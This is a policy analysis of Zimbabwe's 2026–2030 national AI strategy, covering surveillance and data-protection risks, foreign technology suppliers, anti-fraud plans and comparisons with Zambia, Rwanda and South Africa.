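Removing names from records would not always protect people's privacy. An average ward has about 7,700 people, of whom roughly 50 are women aged 34. A record with a woman's age, ward and date of childbirth could easily identify her. If a project needs only totals, as the malaria forecast does, the platform should supply nothing more.

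Pooling data also changes the risk from hackers. Suppose five ministries each have one database with a 10% chance of a serious breach each year, and the breaches are independent.

| | Five separate databases | One pooled database |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one breach in a year | 41% | 10% |
| Chance of losing all five sets of records | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Average number of sets lost per year | 0.5 | 0.5 |

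When specialists are scarce, a fair argument for pooling the records is that a single expert team might halve the risk to the database. Even then, there would be a one-in-20 chance each year of all the records being stolen. A thief would get them already linked, with each person's illness, address and school history together. A safer design would leave the records with each ministry, which would answer approved queries from the platform.

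A breach of biometric data is harder to repair than other breaches because people cannot replace their fingerprints. Zimbabwe took fingerprints and photographs to register voters, and the roll for the 2023 election had about 6.6 million people. If a leak forced the government to recheck and reissue documents for all of them at $10 each, it would cost $66 million, and the old fingerprints would still be exposed. Storing encrypted mathematical templates instead of images would reduce the risk but not eliminate it.

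### Cameras and facial recognition

Zimbabwe's best-documented camera project is a traffic system that the government launched with the UAE-based company Vitronic in May 2024. It began in Harare and Bulawayo, and the government announced a nationwide expansion in June 2025. The software reads number plates and helps enforce traffic rules, but Msonza notes that officials and trade reports also mention crowd control and "monitoring of suspicious behaviour". The initial investment was reportedly $60–80 million, which the company would recover through a share of the revenue, giving it a financial interest in more enforcement.

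Since 2018 the government has pursued facial recognition partnerships with the Chinese companies CloudWalk and Hikvision, but it is unclear from reports of them how many cameras can now recognise faces. Plans for a "Cyber City" in New Harare included facial recognition by CloudWalk and a potential investment of $500 million with the UAE-based Mulk International. The government also reportedly gave CloudWalk citizens' biometric data to train its software, which is hard to reconcile with the strategy's focus on data sovereignty.

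Even fairly accurate facial recognition software would misidentify people in a large crowd. If a camera compared 20,000 people a day with a police watch list and wrongly matched one in 1,000, it would point officers to 20 innocent people every day. Poor light, or faces unlike those in the training data, would increase the error rate.

### What the CIPESA study can and cannot establish

Msonza's study is the broadest account of how AI affects political life in Zimbabwe. It draws on documents, legal analysis and interviews with nine people from civil society, business, universities, the media and government, chosen for their knowledge. Msonza compared their answers with published sources and sorted the results by theme.

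The study found that AI helps journalists transcribe and translate interviews, and that a WhatsApp chatbot called Hanzi answers questions about Parliament. But it concluded that the government's use of AI was leaning towards surveillance, with weak safeguards and little public consultation. Activists described cameras near the offices of non-governmental organisations, courts and protest sites. Women's groups reported that automated accounts were amplifying sexual smears against women in journalism and politics.

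Msonza acknowledges that the number of interviews was small, that officials and companies were less forthcoming than civil society, and that some people feared repercussions for criticising the government. Limited access to documents also made it hard for Msonza to verify claims about state systems. The evidence on particular contracts and shutdowns is therefore stronger than that on how officials use the cameras. Msonza found no public evidence of facial recognition or predictive profiling in the voter registration or digital identity systems, although the law does not clearly prohibit them.

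The study predates the final strategy. Wanyama, who reviewed the final version for CIPESA, considers it weaker on ethics and privacy than UNESCO's recommendation. Wanyama also cites Zimbabwe's score of zero for governance in a 2024 index of responsible AI, which reflects conditions before the strategy.

### The government's case

Mavetera has a strong argument for better defences. ITWeb Africa's *Zimbabwe declares war on rising AI-driven fraud* reports her warning, in a speech in Nyanga, that criminals now use AI to clone relatives' voices and write convincing personal messages. The article puts mobile money fraud at more than $30 million a year, about as much as the ICT ministry's revised budget for 2026, and says phishing and similar attacks have risen by over 40%. It gives no source for these estimates. It also puts internet penetration above 80%, more than double the share of people online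 in early 2025, possibly because the figure counts subscriptions rather than people.

She proposes to "fight AI with AI" through an AI Cyber Shield, a national programme that would strengthen security systems, train 10,000 professionals and detect fraud in real time across banks and telecoms companies. The report gives no budget or deadline and does not state whether the Shield would include the Fusion Centre.

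Much of this work would not require new surveillance. Suppose a pensioner hears what sounds like her grandson's voice and sends $200 to a number she has never used. Her mobile money company can already see that the number received 15 similar payments in the past hour. It could hold the transfer for ten minutes and ask her to call her grandson. The company would not need to listen to the call or tell the government whom she phones.

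The training is also useful regardless of the other proposals. Ministries need people who can secure databases, and some of the 10,000 trainees could learn to audit searches of personal records too.

Mavetera's plan to criminalise AI tools for fraud, including deepfake generators, needs more care. The news organisation CITE uses an artificial presenter called Alice, and the human rights group ZimRights has one called Lungie. Software that creates these presenters could also be used to impersonate a bank manager. The offence should depend on intent to defraud, so that newsrooms and satirists can use the same tools lawfully.

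The government can also point to the strategy's own commitments, which include human dignity, privacy, transparency and accountability, according to the OECD entry, *Zimbabwe National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2026–2030*. Sagomba, in *Unpacking National Artificial Strategy*, describes pages on bias testing, complaints channels and oversight by community councils, national agencies and parliamentary committees. This partly supports the Habari Network's mention of a parliamentary committee. These plans go further than MISA Zimbabwe's criticism might suggest, but neither the OECD entry nor Sagomba explains how they would apply to the Fusion Centre or the Reality Check Platform.

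The government's goals may also conflict. According to ITWeb Africa, Mnangagwa said at the launch that legal limits on AI would protect both national interests and Zimbabweans' dignity. MISA Zimbabwe objects that the strategy never defines the national interest. An official could cite the national interest to justify cameras at a protest, even if protesters argued that dignity required removing them.

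### Safeguards that would answer the critics

Section 86 of the Constitution has a better test for such conflicts. It allows a law to limit most rights only as far as is fair, reasonable, necessary and justifiable in a democratic society. This is close to what Msonza's interviewees wanted, but a court can apply it only if people find out about the surveillance and can afford to sue.

| Risk | Protection that exists | Main safeguard still needed |
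|---|---|---|
| Official "false" ratings | Constitutional freedom of expression | Independent raters, published evidence, a fast appeal |
| Searches of network records | Constitutional right to privacy, ministerial warrants for interception | A judge's approval for searches about a named person |
| Reuse of pooled data | Purpose limits in the Data Protection Act | A permanent log of every search, with outside audits |
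| Biometric leaks | Breach reports within 24 hours | Separate storage, and direct warnings to the people affected |
| Facial recognition | POTRAZ authorisation, if it lists this use as risky | Published contracts and an impact assessment before use |

The government could publish its camera contracts, and POTRAZ could add facial recognition to the uses that need its permission, both at little cost. Kallon and a sympathetic columnist in The Herald have asked for impact assessments. Requiring a judge's approval for searches would take a new law, which should be in force before the Fusion Centre opens.

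POTRAZ may not be the right body to oversee these risks to privacy and free expression. *The Cyber and Data Protection Act* (2026), a Veritas bulletin published in The Zimbabwean, explains that merely holding data on a computer counts as processing it. A human rights group that keeps a list of members on a computer must therefore answer to the same regulator that would have to question the state's surveillance. Veritas considers the Act too broad and vague, though the version of the bulletin in NewsDay (2026) says that Veritas is not accusing POTRAZ of acting oppressively.

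A retired judge with a small technical staff, reporting to Parliament, could inspect the search logs of both the Fusion Centre and the Monitoring Centre. The retired judge could publish how many searches concerned named people, how many had a judge's approval and how many led to a prosecution, without revealing any investigation.

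## Foreign partners and comparison with other African countries

Several of the systems that worry rights groups came from abroad, as did the national computing centre and much of the advice behind the strategy. The sixth pillar, Strategic International Collaboration and Diplomacy, covers dealings with foreign partners. The StratML version of the strategy divides this pillar into five objectives: partnerships, knowledge exchange, common standards, joint training and a voice in international decisions on AI.

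Common standards may be the most practical of these. If Zimbabwe and Zambia accepted the same safety test for loan software, a Harare start-up could take the test once and sell in both countries. A voice in international decisions is harder to turn into measurable results. In a Business Times review, Tashinga Magaya interprets the pillar as a commitment to join the AI work of the UN, the African Union (AU) and the Southern African Development Community (SADC), a 16-country bloc. Magaya calls it the easiest pillar to deliver "because it requires showing up", but doubts that attendance alone will give Zimbabwe much influence.

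### Where Zimbabwe has shown up

Zimbabwe has taken part in international discussions on AI governance. When Cabinet approved the strategy in October 2025, Mavetera thanked UNESCO, the ITU, the AU and SADC for their part in it, Mushonga reports. In November 2026 the social welfare minister, Edgar Moyo, spoke at a UN governance summit in Baku, Azerbaijan. *Zimbabwe eyes AI-driven public services* (Sibanda, 2026) reports that Moyo said citizens' needs should guide the use of AI in public services, and that he cited a survey in which people complained of delays, unequal access to digital platforms and barriers for those with disabilities. Zimbabwe can also attend the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a discussion forum that the UN General Assembly created for all its members in August 2025. The forum cannot make rules for companies.

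Zimbabwe's most useful seat may be on the Africa AI Council, which Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments and companies, set up in November 2025. allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* lists Mavetera among its members, with ministers from Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and other countries. The independent members include the director of the Masakhane African Languages Hub, which works on the kind of language data that Zimbabwe lacks. The state-controlled Herald's *Minister joins Africa Artificial Intelligence powerhouse* calls Zimbabwe a pace-setter and notes that President Mnangagwa had already launched the alliance's continental plan for farm technology, though the launch is not evidence that farmers use the results.

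Zimbabwe seems not to have joined the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), although it promises developing countries technical help and training. Twenty-nine countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). ITEdgeNews' *TICON Africa backs global AI cooperation body* names ten African members, including three of Zimbabwe's four neighbours (South Africa, Zambia and Mozambique). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more countries that signed at the end of July, including Tanzania and Togo but not Zimbabwe.

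That makes 37 founding members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation. IT之家's *我国正推动世界人工智能合作组织实体化运行进程，已有 38 国作为创始成员国加入* (2026), a Chinese report on a government press conference, put the total at 38 by 3 November, so Zimbabwe could be the unnamed last member. If it has not joined, that would be odd given how much Chinese equipment it uses, and there seems to be no official explanation. It has probably missed little so far, because China was still working to get the organisation running in November.

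Talks with individual governments have produced even less in writing. Kunaka reports in *Zim turns to Korea for AI strategy* that Zimbabwe sought South Korea's cooperation on AI and digital skills in June 2026. In October, according to Mupezeni, Mavetera discussed what makes a good partnership at a Zimbabwe-India-Africa technology summit in Harare. There is no public sign that Zimbabwe has signed an AI agreement with South Korea, India or any other foreign government since the strategy's launch.

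### Foreign suppliers and sovereignty

Zimbabwe imports most of its equipment, although Mnangagwa rejects foreign solutions in the strategy's foreword. A reasonable test of sovereignty is what the country would still have if a partner withdrew.

| Partner | What it provides | What Zimbabwe would keep |
|---|---|---|
| China's government and Inspur | The national computing centre | The machines, until parts or support ran out |
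| CloudWalk and Hikvision, both Chinese | Facial recognition partnerships | Any installed cameras, but no control over data already sent abroad |
| Vitronic, based in the UAE | Traffic cameras, in return for a share of the revenue | Depends on the contract |
| Cassava, with Nvidia chips | Rented computing, engineers to teach courses | Skills and finished models, but no machines |
| UNESCO and the ITU | Assessment methods, technical help | Nearly everything |

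Training does best on this test because people keep what they have learned. The computing centre also does fairly well, although it depends on more than one foreign government. The United States added Hikvision to its trade blacklist in 2019, CloudWalk in 2020 and Inspur in 2023, which means American firms need a licence to sell them controlled technology. Chinese servers have commonly used American processors, so a US licensing decision could delay repairs at the centre.

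The clearest failure is that the government reportedly gave CloudWalk biometric data. Zimbabwe could buy a server from another supplier, but it cannot undo the training a company has already done on its citizens' faces. Msonza cites criticism, from as early as February 2023, of the surveillance plans for the new smart city.

A policy brief from the Stimson Center (2026), an American think tank, lists technological dependence and harmful data extraction among the AI risks to which Africa is especially vulnerable, because the continent has only 2% of the world's data centres. It recommends that national AI strategies include cooperation among developing countries. Such cooperation could give Zimbabwe more suppliers to choose from, but the CloudWalk deal also fits this description, according to how China presents its relations with Africa. The terms of a contract matter more than the supplier's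 nationality, so Zimbabwe should insist that its data stay in the country, that another company can take over the system, and that local engineers learn to maintain it.

Terms like these would give Zimbabwe real choices, though not the independence the foreword implies. Talking to South Korea and India as well as China should improve Zimbabwe's bargaining position, provided their systems can work together. If each donor's equipment needs its own software and spare parts, Zimbabwe will depend on several donors instead of one.

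### The African Union's strategy

The AU published its *African Union's *Continental AI Strategy* (2024)* 

in July of that year, and Zimbabwe's plan follows it closely. Wanyama finds the same priorities in both: coordinated governance, digital sovereignty, and AI for farming, health and education. Zimbabwe's plans for crop disease and mining also match the AU's aims on climate resilience and the use of natural resources. Magaya adds that Zimbabwe's foundation phase of 2025–2026 mirrors the AU's own first phase.

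The two documents are similar partly because UNESCO gave technical support to both. SADC officials also contributed to the AU's text. Shared advice should make it easier for neighbours to agree on standards, but it also means the similarity is weak evidence that the plan suits Zimbabwe in particular.

The AU's strategy is not binding, and it leaves members to pass laws, appoint regulators and pay for computers. Wanyama's comparison is therefore about Zimbabwe's own institutions. Zimbabwe is furthest behind on the legal safeguards, accountability and oversight bodies that the AU asks for.

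### Zambia and Rwanda

Zambia and Rwanda are closer comparisons because each has its own national plan to carry out. The Zambian details below come mainly from the OECD's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy of Zambia 2024–2026* (2026). Rwanda's Cabinet approved its National AI Policy in April 2023.

| | Zimbabwe | Zambia | Rwanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published cost | None | Unclear | About $76 million over five years |
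| Leadership | ICT ministry, with a planned council and office | Technology and science ministry, with a council and working groups | ICT ministry |
| Data protection authority | POTRAZ, also the telecoms regulator | Separate commissioner | National Cyber Security Authority |
| Legal backing | Data protection Act, no AI Act | Data protection Act, no known AI Act | Data protection law, no known AI Act |
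| Computing | Larger national centre, Tier IV data centres | Digital infrastructure and shared data | Reliable infrastructure and computing capacity |
| Published results | No known dashboard | Unclear | Unclear |

The biggest difference is that Rwanda estimated the cost of its plan. Its figure is close to the roughly $60 million that four parts of Zimbabwe's plan would cost, although the two figures cover different things. An estimate lets a finance ministry see what it would have to cut if only half the money arrived, though it does not guarantee funding.

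None of the three is known to have a law specifically on AI, so Zimbabwe is not unusually late. Its choice of POTRAZ as regulator is less common. Zambia gave data protection to a separate commissioner, which avoids some of the conflicts that POTRAZ faces, although the commissioner's office is still close to a ministry.

Zambia's AI strategy is due to end this month, judging by the dates in its title. A review of what it achieved, what it cost and which working groups met would be more useful to Zimbabwe than another summit. The two governments could exchange such reviews every year.

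Magaya also traces the six-pillar structure to Egypt's 2021 strategy, but that strategy had four pillars. Magaya probably means Egypt's second strategy, published in January 2025, which had six. Zimbabwe's outline is fairly standard. Rwanda's policy also has six priority areas, and both countries' lists include skills, computing, data and ethics. Zimbabwe's named projects and use of Ubuntu are more distinctive.

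### South Africa's withdrawn policy

South Africa tried to publish a national AI policy at almost the same time as Zimbabwe. Its Cabinet approved a draft on 25 March 2026, twelve days after Mnangagwa launched Zimbabwe's strategy. The government published the draft on 10 April for public comment until 10 June.

The news site News24 then checked the references. At least six of the 67 academic citations reportedly appeared to be AI-generated and referred to articles that did not exist. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April, 16 days after it was published. Around the middle of the year, Magaya reported that the government was redrafting it. It is unclear whether a new version has appeared since.

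Six of the policy's 67 references (9%) were bad, so readers could no longer assume that anyone had checked the evidence. That is especially damaging in a policy about the responsible use of AI, even though the rest of it might still have been sensible. One person could have looked up all 67 references in about a day, at five minutes each.

South Africans still have the same legal protections without the draft AI policy. The Protection of Personal Information Act limits decisions made by software alone, and the Promotion of Administrative Justice Act gives people rights to fair procedure and reasons when public bodies make decisions. King IV, a code of corporate governance, makes company boards responsible for overseeing technology. South Africa's Information Regulator can also impose fines itself, which Zimbabwe's POTRAZ cannot do. In 2023 it fined the South African justice department 5 million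 rand. Someone harmed by an unfair automated decision may therefore be better off in South Africa than in Zimbabwe, even though only Zimbabwe has an AI policy.

### Does Zimbabwe's strategy have a reference list?

Magaya writes in one passage of the review that there is no published reference list, and in another that Zimbabwe has not published an "audited" list, meaning one that someone has checked. These claims differ slightly, because a document could contain footnotes without having an audited list.

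Magaya read the strategy closely, so the stronger claim deserves weight, but no independent source confirms it. The StratML version of the Government of Zimbabwe's text contains no references, but this is weak evidence because that version is an outline of goals and objectives and would probably have omitted them anyway.

If the reference list is missing, nobody can check the strategy's sources as News24 did for South Africa, though this would not mean that officials used AI to write the strategy or invented any evidence. The list would be most useful for the numerical targets. If the 15% rise in maize yields came from a trial, readers could see where the trial took place and whether its farmers had irrigation. If it was only an ambition, the government could say so. Magaya recommends publishing the references and the method used to verify them, which would cost almost nothing.

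### Could Zimbabwe become a regional AI hub?

The government's aim of making Zimbabwe a regional AI hub has received some outside encouragement. After the launch, UN Zimbabwe called the country an "emerging architect" of AI use in Africa, and Dennis Magaya of AI Institute Africa has praised its governance plans. Both judgements concern the plan rather than its implementation, and Kazunga's article in the state-controlled Herald also includes an engineer's caution about delivery.

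A hub should attract business or people from other countries, so spending on AI within Zimbabwe would not by itself make it one. Kazunga cites a UN forecast that the world AI market will grow from $189 billion in 2023 to $4.8 trillion in 2033, or about 38% a year. Zimbabwe produces roughly 0.04% of the world's output, and the same share of the 2033 market would be worth about $1.9 billion, but Zimbabwe could spend all of that on foreign AI services.

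Zimbabwe's case for attracting foreign business is weakest in computing. Cassava's working regional computing system is in Cape Town, and Harare has power cuts, so a foreign customer has little reason to choose it over a larger centre elsewhere. A company looking for a base would also find little reassurance in the country's low e-government ranking.

Zimbabwe also competes with other African countries for firms. Mauritius, another SADC member, published an AI strategy in 2018. Rwanda hosts Smart Africa's headquarters, and South Africa has the region's largest technology market. South Africa's trouble with its policy does not help Zimbabwe much, because firms choose a location mainly for its customers, engineers and electricity.

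Training is more promising. More graduates of the open university's first AI course for teachers studied online from abroad than attended in person. Both groups were tiny, but distance teaching needs no large data centre, and Zimbabwe's reputation for education should help attract students.

Language data may be the best opportunity for cooperation. Most of Zimbabwe's official languages are also spoken in neighbouring countries. Sotho, Tswana, Venda and Xhosa are official languages in South Africa, which has a publicly funded centre for digital language resources, so Zimbabwe could build on existing work in these languages. Tonga has more speakers in Zambia than in Zimbabwe. If 500 hours of speech were enough to adapt a model to Tonga, the two countries could each record 250 and share the result. Zimbabwe could lead the recording of Shona, which is also spoken in Mozambique, and exchange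 its recordings for those of its neighbours. Mavetera could propose this at the Africa AI Council, whose members also include the head of Masakhane's language hub.
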